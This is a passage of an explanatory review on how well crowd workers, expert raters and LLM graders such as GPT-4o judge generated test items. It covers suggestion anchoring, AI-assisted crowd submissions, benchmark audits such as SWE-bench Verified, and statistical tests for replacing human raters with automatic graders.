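Teams often try to save time by showing raters a language model's verdict and asking them to confirm or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* In the main experiment, five workers assigned themes, such as "vaccine hesitancy", to each of 200 quotes from community discussions in New York. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and a control group saw none.

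Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so raters who follow the same suggestion can look more reliable than they are. The workers also felt more confident, but they weren't faster.

The suggestions also inflated GPT-4's measured accuracy. Its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The effect may be smaller when raters check test items, because checking whether a passage states a number leaves less room for judgment than choosing among several themes that could reasonably fit a quote.

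A closer comparison is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which gave people an AI assistant for checking factual claims in AI-generated text. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This suggests showing raters of generated items the relevant part of the source, highlighted, and hiding the automatic grader's assessment.

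Suggestions can still help raters find subtle faults. In the third procedure in the story study, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new raters decided whether they agreed. They flagged 65 summaries, of which 50 were unfaithful, compared with 35 for the original raters and 43 for the authors. The other 15 were false alarms. In one case, GPT-4 listed as an error the claim that a character called Hope was the victim of a curse, and the raters agreed, although Hope says in the story that the curse ruined her life. Anyone who uses this method needs another person to remove such mistakes.

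Reviewers can reduce the influence of automated suggestions by judging an item before they see them. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, its engineers formed their own view from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis.

### Raters who let AI answer

Even if a team hides every machine verdict from its raters, crowd workers can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They studied 408 workers on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026.

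About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those submissions. The true rate for this group could be higher because the count excludes other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. Including Prolific workers who rarely use ChatGPT would presumably lower the average.

For a small team of raters, how use is distributed among workers matters more than the average. If one worker in twenty is a heavy user, a random group of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one. In a project like *YourBench*, one heavy user could supply 300 verdicts.

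AI use may be much more common on some crowdsourcing platforms than on others. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a survey about drones to about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on Mechanical Turk, and recorded their keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of the Prolific group and over 80% of the Mechanical Turk group. The samples were small, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

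AI use is especially hard to detect when raters only click "valid" or "invalid". In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. They usually noticed the writing style, which a click doesn't show. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

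Planted test questions don't solve the problem of raters using AI, because chatbots can pass ordinary attention checks. Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who received that request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered data quality.

A chatbot may give a rater a wrong answer about a test item. If several raters consult the same chatbot, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the team loses the benefit of having several raters. If the team later compares these "human" verdicts with an automatic grader's, it will partly be comparing one language model with another.

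### What later audits found

Faults that raters miss can stay in a published dataset for years. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, re-examined 160 human-labelled examples from each of four datasets about factual consistency. Four language models relabelled the examples, and two of the researchers independently reviewed every case where the models' combined label differed from the original, without seeing either label. The original label was wrong in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset, including 17% of those from Maynez and colleagues' study of news summaries.

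Some of these errors were false alarms. In one case, the original raters rejected the statement that Hillary Clinton was a nominee in 2016, although it was in the source. Nahum and colleagues reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed with the original raters, so the count leaves out any errors that both made.

SWE-bench Verified is a more striking case, because people had vetted it thoroughly before its release. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 software-repair tasks, with three developers assigned to each task. Each developer had first passed a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. The developers rated whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers raised a serious objection. This rule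 removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest.

OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that a model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%): 49 had overly narrow tests, 26 had tests that checked for features the description never mentioned, and seven had other faults. One task came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs. Its description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

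The original developers had looked for exactly these faults and may have caught most of them. They removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were defective, the 82 they missed are about 7% of the known defects. Three independent raters who each catch 60% of defects would miss about the same share. The developers probably missed a larger share than this, because OpenAI expected the strict rule to remove many sound tasks and didn't audit the other 362 that passed. The developers also weren't necessarily familiar with the software they reviewed, although they had time to study it.

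So many of the original tasks were defective that missing even a small share of the defects damaged the benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of it. By early 2026 the best models scored about 81%, so faulty tasks could account for a large part of their remaining errors.

An audit that starts from failures is also likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task in SWE-Bench Pro. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. The figure from the automated review was 4.1%.

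## How closely do automatic graders match human raters?

Published comparisons of automatic graders with human raters report anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none. The graders differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from what each team asked the grader to judge, which items the team chose and how it calculated agreement.

### Three kinds of automatic check

String matching, as in *YourBench*, can catch an invented quotation but can't tell whether a genuine one supports the answer.

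An *entailment model* takes two texts, a premise and a claim, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the claim. Researchers train these models on pairs of texts with known answers. To use one on a test item, a program turns the question and key into a claim, such as "The clinic threw away 14 vials of insulin in March." The model tests whether the item is faithful if the premise is the whole passage, or whether the answer is grounded in the quotation if the premise is only that quotation.

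A general language model can grade the same texts using a written rubric, which lets it handle questions that don't fit the premise-and-claim format, such as whether the passage supports a second answer. Teams also use such models to grade tests of behaviour, where a written specification replaces the passage. But the model may miss anything the rubric leaves out, and may fill gaps in the passage with information from its training.

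The table shows what each check should do with the four clinic items.

| Item | String matching | Entailment from the passage | Entailment from the quotation | Language model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many vials? | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Which organ? | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail, if the rubric rules out outside knowledge |
| 3. How long may a vial keep? | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass | Fail, if the rubric asks for other possible answers |
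| 4. Why did the clinic throw insulin away? | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the rubric asks about the quotation alone |

Entailment models have trouble with item 3 because the passage contains a 28-day rule and nothing in the claim points to the other rule.

Some tools measure relevance instead. *AURA-QG* (K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) counts a question as answerable if a ranking model finds a sufficiently relevant part of the document. It doesn't use an answer key, so it would probably accept item 3. When people compared 24 pairs of question sets, the answerability score matched their preference in 17 cases (71%), and the tool's four scores together matched it in 18 (75%). With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the answerability score's agreement rate is about 51% to 85%, so the score may be little better than chance. Comparing whole sets also doesn't show whether the score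 can identify the bad questions within a set.

### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

The largest of these comparisons, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, covers 45 submissions on 36 topics from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations. The submitted systems answered questions in several sentences and cited web passages as evidence. The task was to judge whether a passage supports a statement, which is also how an item's quotation is checked, although these sentences weren't test items.

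The US standards agency NIST trained the human judges. For each sentence, a judge read the first cited passage and chose full support, partial support or no support. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned one of the same three labels, using a prompt that suggested the "according to" test. On 22 topics, the judges made 6,742 judgements without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and they made another 4,165 judgements.

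When people labelled from scratch, their label matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. The table gives the full breakdown as percentages of all judgements, and some cells are calculated from the published totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Person: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Person: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

These figures give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. In five out of six disagreements, one of the two labels was "partial". The most common disagreement was a person choosing "none" where GPT-4o chose "partial". Overall, GPT-4o gave a higher label than the person in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%.

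A quotation in a test item must support the whole answer, so "partial" and "none" both count as failures. Merging these two grades raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47.

### Help or suggestion?

When people could see GPT-4o's label, the match rose to 72%. They may have rechecked the evidence and noticed something they had overlooked, or they may have accepted the label when they weren't sure.

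The breakdown of disagreements suggests that the labels swayed people more than they helped them find overlooked evidence. Disagreements of one grade fell from 37% of judgements to 20%, but disagreements of two grades stayed at between 7% and 8%. If the labels had mainly helped people find overlooked evidence, there should have been fewer cases where GPT-4o's label was full support and the person's was none, but these rose from 5.9% to 6.3%. People seem to have deferred to the labels mainly on close calls. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the two conditions used different topics.

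The organisers also drew a random sample of 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. Where the original judge had worked from scratch, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Where the original judge had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, the figures were 52% and 37%.

The organisers conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges for this task. That conclusion relies heavily on one independent judge, who, like GPT-4o and the NIST judges, favoured one label. On the 537 pairs, the independent judge chose "full" half the time, GPT-4o chose "partial" about half the time, and the NIST judges chose "none" 47% of the time. But the result does show that the original human labels were a poor standard. If the independent judge was always right, and the NIST judges and GPT-4o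 were right whenever they agreed, then the NIST judges working from scratch were right about 70% of the time and GPT-4o about 78%.

Human judges and GPT-4o also made different kinds of mistakes. People overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge found no support for a sentence saying that two singers were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. People also sometimes chose "full" when the passage gave no support, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also chose "partial" for passages that only shared a theme with the sentence.

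Many of these errors cancel out in averages. The organisers scored each submission by counting full support as 1, partial as 0.5 and none as 0. The human and GPT-4o rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, so they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of submissions in the same order. But GPT-4o gave higher scores, averaging 0.64 across all the from-scratch judgements, compared with 0.53 from people. A team that used GPT-4o to estimate a validity rate would therefore have got a higher figure than one that used human raters, even though the ranking of generators might have been similar.

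GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 56% is mainly of historical interest, but organisers still rely on automatic labels for this task. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that people couldn't complete all 25,032 citation judgements, so GPT-5 Mini supplied the remaining 7,961. The organisers say the reliability of the labels needs more investigation.

### Graders on generated material

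For *DocHop-QA*, the biomedical test, Park and colleagues gave three language models the same four-point rubric that their student raters used and compared the scores on 50 items. In each cell below, the first figure is Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly people and the grader ranked the items. The second is Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for rating scales that gives partial credit when scores are close.

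| Criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is sufficient | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.04 / 0.34 |
| Each piece of evidence is relevant | 0.24 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 0.74 |
| The question is natural | −0.16 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.94 |

AC2 and correlation can rank the graders in opposite orders. On relevance, Qwen has the highest AC2 but almost no correlation with the human scores. Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores is −0.44, which could happen if Qwen consistently scored higher or lower than the human raters.

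Park and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on naturalness to a ceiling effect, because most items got high scores and left little variation to correlate. They prefer AC2 because it handles skewed scores better, and they describe the agreement as substantial on all three criteria. But a ceiling in the human scores can't explain Qwen's near-zero correlation on sufficiency. Gemini's correlation with the same scores was 0.61, so they must have varied enough to allow a much higher correlation than Qwen's.

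Park and colleagues used Qwen, a model that can run on a local computer, to score all 11,379 items. Of these, 92% scored 3 or more for naturalness, 87% for relevance and 76% for sufficiency. On the 50 items that people also rated, Qwen's scores were almost no help in predicting which items people considered better.

Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, tested a different kind of item. They had GPT-5 nano write 10,000 student course reviews, each meant to express a positive, negative or neutral opinion on one to three aspects of a course, such as workload. The intended opinions serve as the answer key, so an item is defective if the review doesn't express them.

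Three annotators read 300 of the reviews and judged whether each declared aspect was present, and with what sentiment, without seeing the declared sentiment. A majority confirmed 70% of the 610 aspects. An automatic audit agreed with the annotators on presence 76% of the time, only six points more than an audit that approved every aspect would have.

The audit also scored each review on how well the text supported its declared opinions. The annotators confirmed 55% of the aspects in the lowest-scoring quarter of the sample and 79% in the highest, so the score is informative. But every review in the top quarter had a perfect score, and the annotators still couldn't find about one in five of the declared aspects in those reviews. Sentiment was a bigger problem. The annotators' reading matched the declared sentiment only 38% of the time, close to the 42% that GPT-5.2 found in a strict audit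 of another sample. The human and automatic checks thus gave similar defect rates for the whole set, although their results often differed on individual items.

Levy and colleagues found much closer agreement. Two experts scored 50 answers from 0 (no support in the answer's documents) to 1 (full support). Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other, and at 0.83 and 0.77 with those of the automatic grader, GPT-5.1. The experts were within 0.1 of each other on 80% of the answers, while GPT-5.1 was within 0.1 of the first expert on only 54%. So the grader followed human judgement well but was noisier than a second expert.

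### Hard cases

Bao and colleagues also used the hard summaries in *FaithBench* to compare a range of automatic detectors with the expert labels. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of acceptable summaries a detector passes and the share of unacceptable ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smaller models trained to check a text against its source | 49% to 55% |
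| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 56% |
| o1-mini and o3-mini, two reasoning models, with a simple prompt | 59% to 61% |
| The same four OpenAI models with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 52% to 59% |
| Two tools that split a summary into sentences or claims | 61% to 62% |

These low scores don't describe ordinary summaries, because the test used summaries that detectors disagreed about. At least one detector must be wrong in each such case, which lowers their measured accuracy. The models are also old by now. The benefit of splitting summaries is more likely to last, because one of the two tools that did so used GPT-4o and scored six points higher than GPT-4o did on whole summaries. Splitting also guards against the averaging that Zhang and colleagues suspected in human raters.

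The experts found some of these cases hard too. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly bad, but 0.58 when the label "questionable" was included. No grader can match the human labels closely on cases where the humans disagree.

### Why newer graders still get such different scores

Automatic graders from 2026 often match people on 80% to 96% of verdicts, but these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the items were sound. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example. Twelve annotators judged the faithfulness of 130 outputs from a method for studying a coding model's goals, and accepted 122 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 93.8% of the outputs, but a grader that accepted every output would have done equally well. GPT-5 caught only one of the eight outputs that the annotators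 hadn't accepted, and its kappa was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with them only slightly more often, on 96.2% of the outputs, but it caught six of the eight, and its kappa was 0.69.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) avoids this problem by using samples in which one of the graders, Gemini 3 Flash, had accepted half the claims and rejected the other half. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each agreed with one annotator on between 80% and 90% of 102 claims, which would give a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. These graders were much better at telling good claims from bad than GPT-5 was in the other study, although their raw agreement was lower.

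Agreement also depends on the scoring scale. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a test of questions about one author's writings, a person and a language model scored answers from 0 to 3. Most disagreements were between 1 and 2, the two grades for partly correct answers. Agreement was more stable, at 82%, when answers were split only into correct and incorrect. Levy and colleagues' data show the same effect. If every score is reduced to above or below 0.5, kappa between GPT-5.1 and the first expert is 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 between the two experts. A single disagreement among the 50 answers would produce either figure. However, a cut-off at 0.5 passes an answer with almost half its claims unsupported.

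Graders and people may also differ in how strictly they apply the same instruction. GPT-4o was more generous than the TREC judges, but in the search study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted. The team suggests that GPT-5.2 was stricter about overstatement. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a person and a language model used the same guide to label statements about places. They agreed on 85% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.69, and the model gave the harsher label in 65% of the disagreements.

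The largest group of disagreements in that study were over general or hedged statements, such as one that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce. The human rater counted these as reasonable inferences from the supplied text, while the automatic grader attributed them to outside knowledge. Neither reading is clearly a mistake, so a better model won't necessarily remove these disagreements, though a clearer rule about inference might.

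Automatic graders match human raters less closely on some tasks than on others. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports on 36 automatic attempts to judge whether passages were relevant to a request. The best agreed with human assessors at rates of only 0.30 to 0.34. Because relevance depends on what the person asking needs, while support depends only on the two texts being compared, high agreement on one task is poor evidence of high agreement on the other.

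### When one model writes and grades the items

Teams often write and grade items with the same model, or with two models from the same company. The grader may then give higher scores to text that resembles its own, which researchers call self-preference. It may also miss the same things the writer missed. For example, a model that overlooked the rule for unopened vials when it wrote item 3 may overlook it again when it checks the key.

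GPT-5.1 wrote and graded the answers in Levy and colleagues' study. It gave an average score of 0.76, against 0.75 and 0.70 from the two experts, and the team attributes the difference to self-preference. The evidence for that is weak, since the experts differed from each other by more than GPT-5.1 differed from the first of them. On 80 other answers, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 0.88 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.86. The team points out that any bias should affect all its configurations alike, because GPT-5.1 wrote every answer. That supports comparing the configurations, but bias could still skew an estimate of how many answers are faithful.

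Two graders can give similar average scores and still disagree about particular answers. On 220 answers, the correlation between Claude Opus 4.7's scores and GPT-5.1's was only 0.44. GPT-5.1 had agreed much better with the human experts, but on a different sample, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable.

Aperstein and Apartsin tested whether their results depended on the auditor and generator sharing a model family. They took real student reviews with human labels and made altered copies of the labels, some with the sentiment reversed and some with an aspect that the review didn't mention. A GPT auditor, from the same family as their generator, agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.56, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from another company, scored 0.62. They conclude that the audit isn't just detecting patterns that GPT models share. But students wrote these reviews, so the test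 had little chance of revealing blind spots that a GPT auditor may share with a GPT generator. A better test would have both auditors judge the GPT-written reviews that the annotators had labelled.

Checking an automatic grader against another company's model may not be enough to confirm its grades. The TREC organisers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the human judges had disagreed. Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch topics and 0.46 on the others, while its kappa with the human judges was −0.20 and −0.06. Both models chose "partial" for about half the pairs, and this shared tendency makes their agreement weaker evidence that GPT-4o's grades were right.

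Overall agreement can also stay high when a grader makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are defective, and a grader catches 80% of the defects and never rejects a sound item. It misses 200 defects and agrees with perfectly accurate raters on 98% of the items. Now suppose half the defects come from misreadings that the grader shares with the generator, and it catches only 20% of those and still 80% of the rest. It then misses 500 defects, but agreement falls only to 95%. To detect the problem, a team has to take the items that raters rejected and count how many the grader also rejected.

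## When can an automatic grader replace human raters?

Teams often justify an automatic grader by how often it matches the majority verdict of a few people. In *HALP* (2026), a study of false statements by models that interpret images, three experts labelled 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. *HALP* presents this as confirmation that GPT-4 is suitable for labelling at scale. But individual experts also disagree with the majority, so the 97% means little unless we know how often they do.

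Assuming two possible labels, the experts' Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 gives a rough estimate of how often the average expert agreed with the majority. If half the examples contained false statements, the average expert also agreed with the majority on about 97%. If only a tenth did, the average expert agreed on 99%, and GPT-4 disagreed with the majority about three times as often as the average expert did. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.

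### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader and each rater with the same group of other people. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, count how many of the others agree with the grader, and how many agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader matched the others at least as well as that person did, and the share on which that person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both shares.
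3. Test whether the grader's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with stricter thresholds to allow for running several tests.
5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half the raters.

Step 3 is a *non-inferiority* test, which checks for good evidence that a new option is no worse than the existing one, or worse by less than a stated margin. An ordinary test may find "no significant difference" only because the sample was small. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample makes the grader more likely to fail.

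Suppose that on 100 items, the grader is closer to the other raters on 6, the left-out rater is closer on 10, and they tie on 84. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 0.90 and the rater's is 0.94, so the grader trails by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04. To win, the grader must be about 1.66 standard errors inside the margin. With a margin of 0.10, it is only 1.5 standard errors inside and falls short. With a margin of 0.15, it is 2.75 standard errors inside and wins.

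Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.20 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. With the same verdicts, the grader in the example would therefore lose to a crowd worker but beat a trained rater. In the paper's experiments, nearly all models failed with margins below 0.05 and nearly all passed with margins above 0.30.

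Published uses of the test vary in how much they prove. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a grader with three graduate students on 120 questions, using a margin of 0.10. The grader won against two of the three, and the paper concludes that its judgements "can be confidently relied on", which is too strong. The result only shows that the grader was about as good as most of the students. *LEXam* (2025), a test based on law exams, used a margin of zero, and its grader beat all three legal experts. However, the experts' scores correlated at only 0.70, and the grader combined several models. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader can't lose to any of the raters if it always gives their average score, so a combined score near the middle has an advantage when experts disagree.

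The test also requires each rater to have judged a fair number of items, preferably 30 or more. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each judged ten pairs of texts, which was too little data to compare the grader with any individual rater.

### Swapping one label per item

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave each label. The test needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people on every item. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three, chosen at random, with the grader's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure based on disagreement, for both the all-human labels and the mixed ones. The grader passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of several hundred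 such samples.

The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

R_h is the human alpha, k is the number of labels per item, and k_c is the value of k for which the researchers chose c. By default c is 0.1 and k_c is 3, so with three labels per item the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. The middle term shrinks the margin for larger panels, where one replacement has less effect.

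Suppose that raters approve 85% of items and any two of them disagree on 10%. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.255, or about 0.61, and the margin is 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.039. Suppose a grader also approves 85% of items but disagrees with a typical rater on 11%. A mixed panel has one human pair and two pairs that include the grader, so average disagreement is (10 + 11 + 11)/3, or 10.7%. Alpha falls by 0.026, which is within the margin, so the grader passes. At 12% disagreement, alpha would fall by 0.052 and the grader would fail. When the grader and raters have the same approval rate, the limit is always 15% above the rate at which two raters disagree, or 11.5% of items here. In practice, a grader has to be far enough below the limit to allow for sampling error.

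Omar and colleagues compare their method with the "Statistical Turing Test" from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025). That test is designed to show whether a model can blend into a group of raters. It tests for equivalence, so the grader fails if agreement rises or falls by too much.

| Test | What the grader replaces | What the grader must show | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
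| Alternative annotator test | Each rater in turn | It matches the other raters about as well as the person it replaces | 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the type of rater |
| Statistical Turing Test | Each rater in turn | Agreement neither falls nor rises much | A fraction of the gap in alpha between two groups of people |
| AltRA-Test | One label per item | Agreement doesn't fall much | A tenth of human disagreement, for panels of three |

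The equivalence test by He and colleagues suits studies of how human opinions vary. GPT-4o mini passed it on film ratings but failed on judging whether political statements were true, although replacing a person with the model barely changed alpha (from 0.098 to 0.100). Equivalence is a poor requirement for a grader that checks test items, because it can reject the grader for being more consistent than the human raters.

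### How often do graders pass?

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. The model passed in 71 pairs (35%) with the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair. The higher figure is probably slightly too high, since trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

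Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the prompt. With the default prompt, every model passed the star-rating task for restaurant reviews, and none passed the tasks of judging how persuasive a text was or how lonely its writer seemed. The raters agreed very closely about loneliness (alpha was 0.90), so an unclear task doesn't explain the models' failure there. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model's labels raised agreement.

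One dataset, of small pictures of animals and vehicles, had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where people are usually right, as they were on 94% of these pictures.

About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median smallest sample needed to pass was 111 items. In simulations, when a grader was better than the simulated people, AltRA-Test accepted it 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. It accepted worse graders less than 5% of the time.

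Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The test's margin grows as human raters disagree more, so a useless grader can pass if the human labels are nearly random. In their simulations, a grader that gave random labels never passed when alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

Whether a model qualifies to replace human raters can depend on the test used. On datasets where both tests could be run, AltRA-Test and the older alternative annotator test agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test but none passed the older test.

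### Faithfulness checks are a hard case

None of the 20 datasets involves checking generated test items. In the closest published case, from Calderon and colleagues, three experts scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source article. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed against all three experts, although its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10. GPT-4o failed against all three, although its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62.

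This is because the experts gave a 5 in 89% of cases, while Mistral gave one in 97% and GPT-4o in only 34%. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a grader that always gave a 5 would pass. GPT-4o may have been much better at telling good summaries from bad, but it lost whenever it gave a 4 to a summary that the experts considered perfect.

In checks of generated items, too, most items usually get the same label. Suppose three raters each approve 93 of 100 items, and any two of them disagree on ten, as in the earlier example of agreement measures. A grader that approves everything disagrees with each rater on only seven items, so it matches them better than they match each other. It would pass the alternative annotator test with any of the recommended margins. It would fail AltRA-Test, though, because that test uses alpha, which corrects for the high approval rate. Adding the grader's labels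 lowers alpha from 0.23 to 0.10, and this drop of 0.13 exceeds the test's margin of 0.08.

Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that weights each item by how rare its majority verdict is. If the raters reject 10 items out of 100, those 10 count as much as the other 90 together. This prevents a grader from passing by approving everything, but the weighted sample has only as much statistical power as about 36 unweighted items.

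AltRA-Test also needs more items when there are only two labels. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 82% of the better graders with two labels, compared with at least 98% with four or more. All five real datasets with two labels had a human alpha of 0.20 or less, so they provide little evidence of how the test would perform in a well-run check that uses "valid" and "invalid". A team doing such a check should plan for several hundred items.

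More items won't help if the raters and the grader make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of items are defective, and the raters reliably reject the obvious half but overlook the rest. A grader that overlooks the same half could easily pass the test, while one that catches every defect would disagree with the raters on 5% of items and probably fail. A strict grader could also fail if, as *Averaging Bias* suggests, people approve a text when most of it is right. Weak raters also make a test easier to pass. In the study of story summaries, Mechanical Turk workers approved 97%, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them almost every time.

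### Does a pass carry over to another generator?

A grader may be good at catching one generator's faults and poor at catching another's, especially if it tends to miss the same faults as the second generator. Studies have not yet tested this directly with generated items, but *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, compares its graders with people separately on human-written and model-written solutions. On the model-written solutions, its main grader was within half a point of the human scores on average. But there were only 15 of these solutions, and the differences varied so much that the true average difference could be about nine points in either direction.

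A grader that does well on one criterion may do poorly on another. On the news summaries, GPT-4o did better than all three experts at judging coherence but worse than all three at judging consistency. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a grader separately in each domain and reporting how many domains it passes in. It also seems sensible to test separately for each generator and for each criterion, such as clarity or grounding, because a pooled test can hide a failure in one group.

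Testing a grader separately on each generator takes many ratings, though. With 100 items from each of the 26 generators in *YourBench* and three ratings per item, it would take 7,800 ratings, more than the 6,000 collected for the whole study. A team could instead test the grader on a few dissimilar generators, plus any from the grader's own model family.

### The case for accepting a small loss

Omar and colleagues argue that a grader can be worth using even if it isn't as good as a person, because its labels cost much less. This is persuasive when the aim is to remove bad items. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are defective, a human rater catches 60% of defects, and a grader catches 55%. If the team can afford human ratings for only 2,000 randomly chosen items, with one rater per item, it will remove about 120 defective items. With the grader, it can check all 10,000 items and remove about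 550.

The argument depends on knowing how large the loss is, and a pass doesn't show that, because the margins limit the loss of agreement rather than the number of missed defects. If a sample of 100 items contains ten known defects and the grader catches six, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 31% to 83%. Narrowing that interval takes many more defective items.

Passing AltRA-Test shows that a grader can stand in for one human rater, but not for a whole panel, because the test keeps two human labels on every item. Running the same grader three times won't provide three independent opinions, because its mistakes will tend to repeat.

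A small loss of accuracy matters more when the team wants to publish a validity rate, because an automatic grader's mistakes bias the rate just as a human rater's do, and checking more items doesn't remove that bias.

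## How can a small human sample correct automatic grading?

An automatic grader's mistakes bias a validity rate, but a team can estimate and remove the bias by having people rate a random sample of the items the grader has judged. The grader doesn't have to be accurate enough to replace human raters, because the human verdicts set the level of the estimate and the grader's verdicts only make it more precise.

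### The basic correction

The method has four steps:

1. The grader judges every item, and the team calculates its pass rate.
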